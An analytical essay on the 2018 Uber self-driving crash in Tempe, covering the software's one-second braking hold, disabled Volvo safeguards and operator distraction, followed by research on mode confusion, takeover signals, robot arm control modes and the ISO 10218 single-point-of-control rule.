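Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at about ten in the evening, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed her. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and from a camera pointed at the operator.

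### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified Herzberg as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path yet |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
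| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The operator looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer left 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

The software used an object's class and earlier positions to predict where it would go. It predicted, for instance, that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and her positions over a second or two would have shown this, but the software rarely kept them that long. It also was not programmed to predict by default that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from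 the movements of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she was too far into the lane for that, and the software treated the situation as an emergency.

### Action suppression

Uber defined an emergency by the braking needed to prevent a collision. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the threshold was a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which the deceleration changes, so a low limit makes the car build up its braking gradually. An emergency triggered a procedure called action suppression:

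1. The software held back its planned braking for one second.
2. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take control, but the software did not alert her.
3. If the danger remained and braking within the two limits could prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as they allowed.
4. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, the car sounded an alert and started to slow down gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

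The NTSB found that the software alerted the operator only when the hold ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says instead that the alert came when the hold began. The NTSB could not establish whether the car had started its gradual slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

Uber told investigators that it was worried, reasonably, about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. Between September 2016 and the crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times, although the NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of these collisions. The NTSB accepted that a brief hold could make technical sense in experimental software, but only if something else would protect people when the hazard was real.

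The hold uses up a lot of road. At 45 mph, or 20.1 metres a second, the distance the car needs to stop is

20.1 × 1 + 20.1² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 20 + 29 = 49 metres.

The car travels the first 20 metres during the hold. The other 29 are the distance it would need to stop if it braked at 7 m/s² from the start. But jerk is limited to 5 m/s³, so the car needs 1.4 seconds to reach that rate, which adds 13 or 14 metres.

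The procedure also made hard braking almost impossible for a real, stationary obstacle. Suppose the car is doing 45 mph and a fallen tree lies 28 metres ahead. Stopping in time takes about 7.2 m/s², just over the threshold, so the software waits. A second later the tree is 8 metres away and stopping takes about 26 m/s², far more than the brakes can deliver. The car therefore sounds its alert and slows down gently. It would brake hard after the hold only if stopping had become easier, for example because the obstacle had moved.

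In Tempe, the car was doing 43 mph and had a little over 20 metres left when the hold began. Some rough arithmetic, ignoring the time brakes take to respond, shows what the software's limits cost:

- At a steady 7 m/s², the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop. It would have reached Herzberg's position at around 20 mph.
- With the jerk limit as well, it would have reached her position at somewhere in the low to mid 30s.
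- Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. This would have stopped it in about 21 metres, roughly the distance it had.

Removing only the hold would therefore have reduced the impact speed only modestly. The limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake mattered at least as much.

### The safeguards Uber had removed

The Volvo came with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the Volvo and Uber systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands to follow.

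Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 simulations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

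Uber had also removed an operator from each test car. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road and a second recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars. We can't know whether a second operator would have saved Herzberg, because that person might have been looking at the laptop when she appeared. But a colleague in the next seat would have made it much harder for the operator to stream a television show.

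Cameras inside the cars could have made up for some of this, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash before it happened. Uber knew that some operators did not watch the road, but it still relied on a single operator as the main safeguard in an emergency.

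### Why this was not plain mode confusion

The operator knew the software was driving. About 19 minutes before the crash, it had alerted her that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, recorded the event on the tablet and switched the software back on. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB ruled out poor knowledge of the system as a factor.

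Automation complacency fits the evidence better than mode confusion. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg one lap later. She may still have expected the car to brake for a person in the road, which would be a form of mode confusion, but no evidence shows that she did, and she could have looked away without expecting it.

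Complacency explains what the operator did, but not why the car did not brake after calculating that it was about to hit something.

### What makes a decision unowned

An unowned decision is one for which, at the moment it is needed, no controller meets all three of these conditions:

- **Permitted:** the rules and the design allow the controller to make the decision and carry it out.
- **Able:** the controller has the means and enough time.
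- **Informed:** the controller has the information to recognise that the decision is needed. For software, this means only that its calculations identify the danger.

Information usually counts as part of ability, but it helps to separate them here. The operator had working brakes and enough time, and for several seconds lacked only the information that someone was in the road.

The decision in Tempe was whether to brake hard for Herzberg.

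| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 to 3.9 | Permitted and able, but not informed, because it predicted no collision | Permitted and able, but not informed, because she was looking down |
| 3.9 to 1.2 | Permitted and able, but not informed, because it kept discarding Herzberg's track | Permitted and able, but not informed |
| 1.2 to about 1 | Informed and able to reduce the impact, but not permitted to brake | Permitted, but not informed and almost out of time |
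| About 1 to 0.2 | Informed, but not permitted to brake | Permitted and becoming informed, but too late to avoid the crash |
| 0.2 to 0 | Informed, but permitted only to slow down gradually | Permitted and informed, but no longer able |

Volvo's emergency braking was not permitted to act at any point.

When the hold began, all three conditions were met in the car, but not by any single controller. The software had the information and the brakes, while the operator had the permission. Reviewers who checked only that the car could detect a collision and brake, and that somebody had authority over it, would have found no problem.

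### Did the decision belong to the operator?

Uber's procedures formally assigned the decision to intervene in an emergency to the operator. They told operators to monitor the road and keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Operators' training included dummies that imitated people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber could dismiss operators for holding a phone while driving. An operator who followed these rules would have had the permission, ability and information needed to intervene.

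The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It allowed for the possibility that even an attentive operator would not have noticed her until the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact.

This estimate looks cautious. The NTSB put the last chance to stop at about two seconds before impact, close to the 2.1 seconds the car needed to come to rest. But a braking car covers less distance in that time than one moving at a steady speed. Two seconds before impact, the car was still about 36 metres from Herzberg, and at 0.92 g it could stop from 44 mph in about 21 metres. An operator who began to brake slightly later could still have stopped short of her.

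Assigning someone a decision does not make them able to make it. The operator had to notice the hazard with no signal from the car, after months of uneventful laps, and people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails. Action suppression then made the software's response depend on her attention, but the software did not check whether she was paying attention. If the car had withheld braking only while a camera showed the operator watching the road, it would at least have tested the assumption that she was attentive.

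An alert at the start of the hold would hardly have helped, because it would have come 1.2 seconds before impact, less than half the average takeover time in experiments. The hold could only work if the operator had already seen the danger. An earlier signal would have been more useful. The software had detected something in the road more than four seconds before the hold began, but it kept changing its classification of the object. It could have responded to these changes by slowing the car or alerting the operator. Whether such alerts would be practical depends on how often the software changed its classifications in ordinary traffic.

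Each argument is right about a different part of the six seconds. For most of that time, the operator could have noticed the danger by looking up, which was her job. In the last 1.2 seconds, it was too late for her to act, and only the software had both the information and the means to soften the impact.

Calling a decision unowned describes a gap in control at a given moment. Blame for the gap is a separate question, so the term does not excuse the operator. Someone who texts at the wheel of an ordinary car also leaves the decision to brake without an owner, and that is the driver's fault. In Tempe the gap arose because the operator was not watching and the design held back the brakes on the assumption that she was.

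### Probable cause and prosecution

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of risks, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. The NTSB traced all three to a poor safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the crossing by Herzberg, whose blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicates impairment.

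Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the findings but applied the term "automation complacency" to Uber's managers as well as the operator. In his view, the managers dropped the second operator because everything had been going so well.

The human factors specialist Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, accepts almost all of the NTSB's analysis but rejects its conclusion. He argues that if people inevitably monitor reliable automation badly, the cause lies with whoever put the operator in that position. Uber had far more time and knowledge than she did to prevent the crash. Green suspects that investigators tend to assign "probable cause" to the last person who could have changed the outcome.

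Green's argument about Uber is persuasive, but "inevitably" goes too far. Everybody's attention wanders on the seventy-third lap, but streaming a show for the whole trip is different. Green also treats the car as a Level 3 vehicle that should have given its supervisor a timely takeover request. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road constantly, so she was not entitled to wait for one. He thinks Herzberg's own behaviour was probably the major cause. Herzberg could have waited for the car to pass, but Uber's operators routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, so the company had good reason to expect it.

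Accounts differ on what the operator was looking at. She told the NTSB she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. According to Green, she said she was using Slack, a messaging app, for work. Records from the streaming service show that her account played a television program continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers the entire trip. The records cannot show whether every glance was at the program. Uber would be partly responsible if she had to read work messages while driving, but she needed to watch the road in either case.

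The NTSB does not determine legal fault. The criminal case moved from Maricopa County to Yavapai County because of a potential conflict of interest, and in March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020 a Maricopa County grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

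In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. It does not require proof that the defendant caused a death, so her plea does not establish how much of the crash was due to her and how much to Uber's design. The outcome partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, since the only person convicted was the one in the driver's seat. But unlike someone with no control, she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road.

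### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing in December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a top speed of 25 mph, after changing all three conditions.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also abolished action suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the severity of a crash. The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³, which cuts the time needed to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to 0.35. Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on after Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority.

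Uber also put a second operator back in the car. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber ran the crash data through its newer software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Uber ran the test itself on a crash its engineers had studied for months. Uber also said that removing action suppression had not led to more false emergency braking, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph. At 25 mph, a car braking at a steady 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres and seldom needs to brake hard for something it has seen in time. At 45 mph, the false alarms that had led Uber to suppress braking could still be a problem.

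## Showing the operator who has control

After the Tempe crash, Uber added a chime that reminded operators to watch the road but gave no information about what the car was doing. Someone who shares control with a machine needs to know who controls each part of the task, what the machine will not do, what will change next, and who must act if something fails.

An icon that shows only whether the automation is on gives the operator very little information about who has control. In the last minute before the Key Largo crash, for example, McGee's Autopilot was on while he was pressing the accelerator.

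| What the driver needed to know | The answer at that moment |
|---|---|
| Who controls each part of the task? | The car steers, and the driver sets the speed |
| What will the car not do? | The cruise control will not brake |
| What will change next? | The cruise control will resume at its set speed when the driver releases the pedal |
| Who must act if something fails? | The driver |

An operator cannot work out the first three answers from an "on" icon, and the fourth has to come from training or the manual. McGee's dashboard was better than an icon because it warned him that the cruise control would not brake, but he still crashed. Operators therefore need more than the right information on a display.

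Pilots who described incidents to Woods and Sarter asked similar questions about what the automation was doing, what it would do next and how they had got into the current mode. The last question matters because a pilot who doesn't know what caused a mode change may cause it again.

### Looking at a display without understanding it

Eye-tracking can test whether operators miss mode changes only because they never look at the display. If so, a more noticeable display would solve most of the problem. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment in which ten captains and ten first officers, all of whom flew the Boeing 747-400 for a living, flew a simulator of that aircraft from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and tested their knowledge of the automation afterwards.

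*Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, by Mumaw and Billman, describes a study of 20 pilots in which researchers put the aircraft into a mode called VNAV ALT during cruise. In this mode the aircraft stays level when it reaches the point where it should start down. To descend on schedule, the pilot has to change to VNAV PTH, which follows the programmed path. Only four of the pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine looked at the wrong mode on the display and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots who failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why.

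This leaves seven pilots who apparently never looked. Suppose a brighter display had caught the attention of all seven, and the four pilots who acted had all read the mode. Then four of the 13 pilots who looked did the right thing. At the same rate, about two of the seven would have done so, raising the total from four to six of the 20 pilots. The numbers are small and the scenario was a deliberate trap, but the results suggest that even with a brighter display, most of these pilots would still have been flying level at the top of the descent.

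Mumaw and Billman could not tell whether the nine pilots did not notice the letters after "VNAV" or read them without knowing what they implied. A display that showed the predicted path staying level past the descent point might have helped in either case. Woods and Sarter recommend displays of this sort, which show coming events and let a pilot spot something abnormal at a glance. They doubt that minor changes to the existing mode labels would help much.

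Telling operators to try harder is not a promising alternative. According to a NASA report on how pilots monitor the flight path, attention can decline considerably within 15 minutes, and urging people to stay vigilant will not work.

### A pedal that the user must hold down

Another approach is to let people feel the mode instead of having to look for it. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992) tested this in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback* with the text editor vi. In one mode the keys insert text, and in the other some of the same keys move the cursor. Twelve experts and twelve novices had to insert a word at dozens of places in a document while a second computer interrupted them every few seconds.

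Each person tried four versions of the editor. They changed mode either with keys or by holding down a foot pedal while they inserted text. With each method, the screen either stayed white or turned dark pink in insert mode.

Both the pedal and the pink screen reduced mode errors, but the pedal had the larger effect. It accounted for 11 to 16% of the variation in the number of errors, compared with 4 to 5% for the screen colour. The pedal also helped people resume editing faster after an interruption, whereas the colour made no difference. The experts gained nothing from the pink screen when they already had the pedal. Few visual signals are more conspicuous than a whole screen changing colour, so this is good evidence that a visual signal is not always the best one.

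Sellen and colleagues then tested whether the pedal helped only because it left the fingers free. They gave 15 more experts a third option, a pedal that they pressed once to enter insert mode and again to leave it. The held pedal produced the fewest errors. On the stricter count of errors, the press-once pedal was no better than the keys, so the benefit came from holding the pedal and not from using a foot.

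The looser count included extra presses of the Escape key, which experts often made when they were unsure of the mode. These presses do no harm in vi, because Escape always leads to the same mode. Users can't take the same precaution with a press-once pedal, because an extra press puts the editor into the wrong mode. The autopilot in Rushby's model had the same flaw, since a second press of the capture button cancelled the first. Separate "on" and "off" controls let an unsure operator get to a known state without first finding out the current one.

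Held controls have drawbacks. The 15 experts mistimed the held pedal 18 times and the press-once pedal twice. Sellen and colleagues counted these slips separately from mode errors. In a text editor they affect a letter or two, but in a robot they could cause an unwanted movement. An operator also couldn't hold down a pedal for a ten-hour flight, so held controls suit short, unusual states.

A held control also doesn't show what will happen when the operator lets go. Degani's foot on the accelerator kept his cruise control overridden, and the trouble began when he lifted it. Designers should make letting go lead to a safe state. For this reason, the handheld control boxes that technicians use near industrial robots often have a three-position switch. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch in the middle position, and it stops if a frightened technician lets go or squeezes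 hard.

Pressure on a control does not prove that the person is paying attention, or even conscious. In January 2003 a passenger train derailed at speed near Waterfall, Australia, killing seven people, after its driver apparently had a heart attack. The train would have stopped if his foot pedal had been released, but the inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had probably held the pedal in place.

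### Sounds, vibrations and lights at the edge of vision

Most machines will still need signals for changes that the operator did not make. Sellen and colleagues distinguish feedback present before the operator acts from feedback that only follows an action. They cite a 1986 experiment by Andrew Monk in which each keystroke made a sound that depended on the mode. The sounds cut mode errors by a third, although a user heard the first one only after pressing a key. Feedback that arrives after the action is fine for typing but less useful when the action is hard to undo.

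Two cockpit simulator studies tested signals for mode changes that the pilot had not commanded. *Good vibrations* (Sklar and Sarter, 1999) compared the usual visual display with vibrations on the body and with both together. Pilots detected more changes and responded faster in both conditions with vibration. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* reports that pilots given vibrations noticed nearly all the changes. They responded to one event in about two seconds instead of five, and to most others about a second faster. But they sometimes missed a vibration when they were using the arm wearing the device, for example to move the aircraft's controls.

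In *Peripheral visual feedback* (2001), Nikolic and Sarter tested two displays that pilots could see out of the corner of the eye. With these displays, pilots noticed more changes and responded sooner than with the standard display, and they did no worse on their other tasks.

Both studies had encouraging results for noticing a change, which is easier than understanding it. A driving experiment by Bastiaan Petermeijer and colleagues (2017) shows the difference. Twenty-four people in a simulated automated car received takeover requests by sound, seat vibration, or both when a stationary vehicle blocked the lane. With both signals, they touched the steering wheel faster than with vibration alone, but they did not brake or change lanes any sooner. Some signals came from only the left or the right, but almost everybody overtook on the left regardless, and most had not realised that the signals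 had a direction. They had received no instructions about this, so a little training might have changed the result.

In a simulator study, Shadan Sadeghian Borojeni and colleagues (2016) used lights in drivers' peripheral vision to request a takeover. Drivers reacted faster when the lights also gave some information about the situation, and their workload did not increase. Making the lights move had no effect on how well the drivers took over.

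A steering wheel that pushes gently also shows a driver that the automation is working, but the end of the push is a poor signal that the automation has stopped. Drivers briefly steered worse when such guidance stopped without warning, and some of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's study took minutes to notice that the runway signal had failed. People easily miss it when something disappears, so a machine should add a signal when it stops, not just remove one.

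### Robot arms with too few joystick axes

Modes are an everyday problem for some wheelchair users who have a robot arm. Placing a robot's hand anywhere, at any angle, takes three directions of movement and three of rotation. Opening and closing the fingers makes seven. If the person's control has fewer axes than this, the designer usually divides the movements into modes:

number of modes = 7 ÷ number of axes, rounded up.

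A three-axis joystick needs three modes, an ordinary two-axis joystick needs four, and a single-axis device needs seven. Pushing the joystick forward may move the hand towards a cup in one mode and tilt the hand in another. If the person is already holding the cup, a mode error spills the drink.

Laura Herlant, Rachel Holladay and Siddhartha Srinivasa (2016) interviewed daily users of one such arm, the Kinova JACO, and found that changing modes was a key problem. They then timed people without disabilities and found that they spent about 17.4% of their task time changing modes. Removing every mode change would therefore shorten a five-minute task by at most 52 seconds. The daily users also complained about the mental effort, which task times do not measure.

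Herlant and colleagues had software change the mode automatically when doing so would save the most time. People were more satisfied with this help, but that does not show that they made fewer mode errors. An automatic switch is an indirect mode change, the same kind that confuses pilots. It saves the user the work of switching, but the user may push the joystick just after its meaning has changed. A cautious version would show the suggested mode and let the user accept it with a small movement, though this would save less time.

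Deepak Gopinath and Brenna Argall (2017) instead wrote software that chooses the mode in which the person's next movement would reveal most about the goal. If two cups stand side by side, a push to the left or right shows which one the person wants, but a push upwards does not. This helps the robot assist sooner, but the most revealing mode may not be the one the person was about to use.

Dylan Losey and colleagues (2020) removed mode switching. Their software learns from demonstrations which combinations of movements are useful and maps them onto a joystick, so pushing it in one direction might produce a whole pouring motion. In two user studies, people completed eating and cooking tasks more efficiently with this software, and found them easier, than with the alternatives, which included ordinary mode switching.

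The arm no longer has a mode button, but the same push can still do different things in different places. Bredereke and Lankenau define modes by behaviour, so by their definition the arm may still have some modes, without names or a display. This doesn't have to matter if the arm does what its user expects, but when it doesn't, she can't look up which mode it is in.

### Taking over from a learned policy

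Some robots now run on a learned policy, software that has learned from examples what to do in each situation. A person often supervises and takes over when the robot is about to fail, and each takeover gives the robot a new example to learn from.

If the person decides when to take over, they have to watch constantly. In ThriftyDAgger, a system developed by Ryan Hoque and colleagues (2021), the robot instead requests help when a situation looks unlike anything in its training or when it estimates that it is unlikely to succeed. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing another task that needed concentration. Both the people and the robots performed better with ThriftyDAgger than with the next best method. This supports letting robots request help when one person supervises several of them, although a robot would not request help for a failure it did not predict.

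An operator who accepts a takeover request still has to match the robot's position. If she controls the robot by moving a smaller copy of its arm, the copy may be in a different position when she takes over, and the robot will jerk to match it. *RoboCopilot* (2025), a system for training two-armed robots, addresses this by linking the robot and the operator's controls in both directions. While the policy is driving the robot, the controls can follow its movements, so they are already in the right position when she takes hold. She can also feel what the robot is doing. The same idea would have prevented the mismatched levers at Nogales. The published experiments show that the system is useful for teaching robots, but they don't measure how many takeover errors it prevents.

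Woods and Sarter object to any arrangement in which the machine either does the whole job or hands it all back, because the person then takes over a deteriorating situation without help. A robot that cannot grasp a slippery bottle could instead ask where to grip it and keep doing the rest itself.

### Four rules for designers

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen guidelines based on a review of 120 articles. The guideline on modes is to show the current mode, how the machine works in it, what its goals are, and what will make it change to another. Jalaeian and colleagues revised the guidelines in response to trials by eight practitioners and then thirteen others. They did not test whether designs that follow the guidelines lead to fewer errors, and they say such tests are still needed.

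Four more specific rules have some evidence behind them, though not all of the same strength.

A short or hazardous mode should last only while the operator holds a control. The two studies with pedals give this recommendation the best experimental support, but only for text editing. The accidents and near misses with pedals show that the designer must also choose carefully what happens when the operator releases the control.

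Both parties should confirm every transfer of control by checking its effect. A light that shows only that someone pressed a button would not be enough. The evidence for these checks comes from accidents such as those of the *John S. McCain* and the *BBC Africa*.

The machine should give notice before it changes the mode on its own. Remo van der Heiden and colleagues (2017) tested this in a driving simulator with people who were using their phones. When a sound came well before the takeover request, they looked at the road more and set the phone task aside earlier, which made the handover safer. BlueCruise could sound a chime at 78 mph, before the car reaches the speed at which hands-free mode ends. Advance notice is possible only when the machine can predict the change, so a sudden sensor failure needs a different response.

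Finally, the machine should have different signals for "acting", "waiting for you" and "unable". The "acting" signal should show which part of the task the machine is doing, such as steering. The "waiting for you" signal should show what the operator must decide and what the machine will do if nobody answers. The "unable" signal means that someone else must act now. A console should also distinguish "broken" from "not in control", which the crews of the *McCain* and the *Manawanui* confused. This rule is inferred from such accidents, and an experiment could test it by measuring how quickly crews correctly diagnose the problem with each kind of display.

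"Unable" is the hardest signal to get right, because a machine can give it only if it detects its own limit. The Ford Mustang Mach-Es in San Antonio and Philadelphia could not have warned of a danger they had not detected. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend displaying how the machine interprets its surroundings, so that a person can spot errors. A driver might notice that a stopped car ahead is missing from the dashboard display, but only if she is looking at both the road and the display.

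A machine can also have difficulty for some time before it fails. Woods and Sarter describe autopilots that silently compensate for a problem, such as ice on the wings, until they reach their limit. The pilots then take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. A human colleague would have mentioned the growing effort. Woods and Sarter recommend feedback that increases in stages as the automation approaches its limit, because an alarm with a single threshold tends to sound too early or too late.

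### Fewer modes instead of more signals

These signals compete with one another. Woods and Sarter warn that adding an alert for every problem produces more data without better feedback, and that a warning during a difficult moment may only make the crew want to silence it. A loud warning doesn't guarantee a response. According to Mumaw and Billman, pilots in several accidents kept pushing the nose down while a recorded voice repeated "terrain, terrain", in some cases for as long as ten seconds. Jalaeian and colleagues advise using the least forceful signal that will work and making sure that one signal cannot mask another.

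These objections are strong enough that a designer should first ask whether the machine needs the mode. With n modes there are up to

n × (n − 1)

possible changes from one to another. Twenty modes allow 380 changes, while five allow only 20. A mode that no longer exists needs no label, no alert and no training, and it cannot confuse an operator who never looks at the display.

Removing modes is difficult in practice because each one has customers who use it. Woods and Sarter found that airlines teach pilots a "basic" set of modes and leave them to learn the rest on the job, which suggests that some modes are dispensable, but airlines differ on which modes are basic. Schutte, Goodrich and Williams go much further in *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, which describes a NASA design where the pilot directs the automation with only a stick and a throttle.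 As with the learned joystick, this simplifies control only if each stick movement has a predictable result.

A less drastic option is to keep the modes and block the mode changes that cause trouble. Rushby's last repair to his model autopilot did this without requiring the pilot to notice anything, but designers need to search for mode confusion again after each such repair.

The case for fewer modes rests more on this reasoning than on experiments. The studies of robot arms found that people worked faster or were happier with less switching, but they did not measure mode errors. The pedal experiments measured mode errors and reduced them, but kept both modes. A useful next study would compare a better display, a held control and one fewer mode, using the same people and the same task, and interrupting them as often as Sellen and colleagues did.

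## Showing bystanders who controls a robot

A display on the operator's console does not help bystanders. An untrained visitor who meets the medicine robot in a hospital corridor can't see the desk upstairs where the porter may or may not be steering it. What she can expect of the robot depends on its authority state, meaning which controller may currently act and who must act if something goes wrong.

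| What the visitor wants to know | If the robot is driving itself | If the porter is steering |
|---|---|---|
| Whom can she talk to? | The robot, if its software handles speech | The porter, if the robot has a microphone |
| Has it seen her? | Only if the software has detected her | Only if she is on camera and the porter is looking |
| Will a raised hand stop it? | Only if the software recognises the gesture | Only if the porter sees it in time |
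| Is somebody watching her? | Perhaps not live, but the robot may be recording | Probably |

The robot may look and move exactly the same in both cases.

### One controller at a time in the factory

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has a rule about who may command a robot. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot itself, and *Part 2* (2025) covers the complete installation. *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011* (Nelson Shea, 2022) summarises the final draft. Nelson Shea works for the manufacturer Universal Robots and, according to Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards*, convenes the ISO working group on the subject.

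The draft requires an automatic mode and a reduced-speed manual mode, with a faster manual mode as an option. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes a selector, such as a key switch, that locks in each position and has only one mode per position. Access codes can replace the key. The draft also requires any portable control unit that can start the robot, even a phone, to have an emergency stop and an enabling device (the three-position switch on handheld control boxes). A tablet that only monitors the robot needs neither.

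The single point of control rule requires a robot under local control to accept commands from only one source at a time. The 2011 edition already required that, while a technician controlled the robot through a handheld unit, no other source could start it or change the selection of local control. Nelson Shea says the revision of Part 1 changed the wording a lot but the requirement only a little. She was describing a draft and warned that it could still change, so the final wording may differ. The rule is still in the standard, since both published parts have a clause on single point of control.

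Under this rule, a technician adjusting the gripper doesn't have to wonder whether a colleague at the main console will start the robot, because the robot will ignore the colleague's command. European machinery law has a similar rule for machines with several control positions, but it exempts stop controls. The exemption matters for bystanders, who should be able to stop a robot they have no authority to steer. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the European version of Part 1, lists the single-control clause among those meant to satisfy the law's rule on control positions.

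The rule makes the robot less flexible. An expert in another city can't move a jammed arm while it is under local control, even if the technician beside it wants her to. If he goes to lunch without switching back to remote control, somebody has to walk over to the robot to do it. Designers could let the remote expert override him in an emergency, but then he would again have to worry about the robot moving unexpectedly.

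The draft also requires only performance level a, the lowest of five reliability levels, for single point of control, whereas activating a mode requires level d. Under the standard that defines these levels, level a allows an average of one dangerous failure every 10,000 to 100,000 hours. For a robot that runs 2,000 hours a year, that is one failure every 5 to 50 years, compared with one every 500 to 5,000 years at level d. The lower target is defensible, because a failure would hurt someone only if another station also sent a command and the enabling device did not stop the robot.

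Nelson Shea presents German figures in which industrial robots caused between 72 and 170 injuries a year from 2011 to 2018, counting only injuries that kept someone off work for at least three days. The number did not rise as robot use grew. This is encouraging evidence from real workplaces, but fences, training and speed limits also protect workers, so it does not show how much the single-control rule contributes.

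People also can't tell from the rule who the one controller is. Universal Robots lets another computer query whether a robot "is in remote control", and the robot's software returns "true" or "false". A person standing next to the robot needs the same information in a form she can see or hear.

ISO 10218 also doesn't apply to the robots that most bystanders meet. ISO excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. The standard is meant for workplaces with trained adults and no public access, so neither the hospital visitor nor a guest in a home with a humanoid robot can rely on it.

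### Lights, movement, sound and eyes

Factories already use coloured lamps, usually to show a machine's condition. Red means danger, yellow means something abnormal, and green means normal operation. A green lamp could be correct whether the robot is driving itself or a person is steering it from another building.

Most experiments with mobile robots have the same limitation. Kim Baraka, Stephanie Rosenthal and Manuela Veloso (2016) tested animated lights on CoBot, a robot that runs errands at Carnegie Mellon University. In an online study, they showed people nine scenarios, such as something blocking the robot, with three light animations. The lights helped people work out what the robot was doing when the scene gave few other clues. But a robot can be blocked whether a person or its software is steering, so knowing that it is blocked doesn't tell bystanders who controls it.

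Movement can show where a robot is going. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa (2013) found that people guess a robot arm's goal sooner if the arm exaggerates its path, for example by swinging wide of the object it isn't reaching for. Justin Hart and colleagues (2020) compared two ways for a robot to show which side of a corridor it would take, an LED turn signal and an on-screen head that turned to look that way. People understood the head more easily. An earlier study by the same group found that the turn signal worked better if people had just seen the robot use it.

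Elizabeth Cha and colleagues (2018) gave a robot artificial operating noises and found, in a study of 24 people, that both kinds they tried helped participants tell where it was. The noises would work equally well if a remote operator were driving the robot, so they wouldn't show bystanders who controls it.

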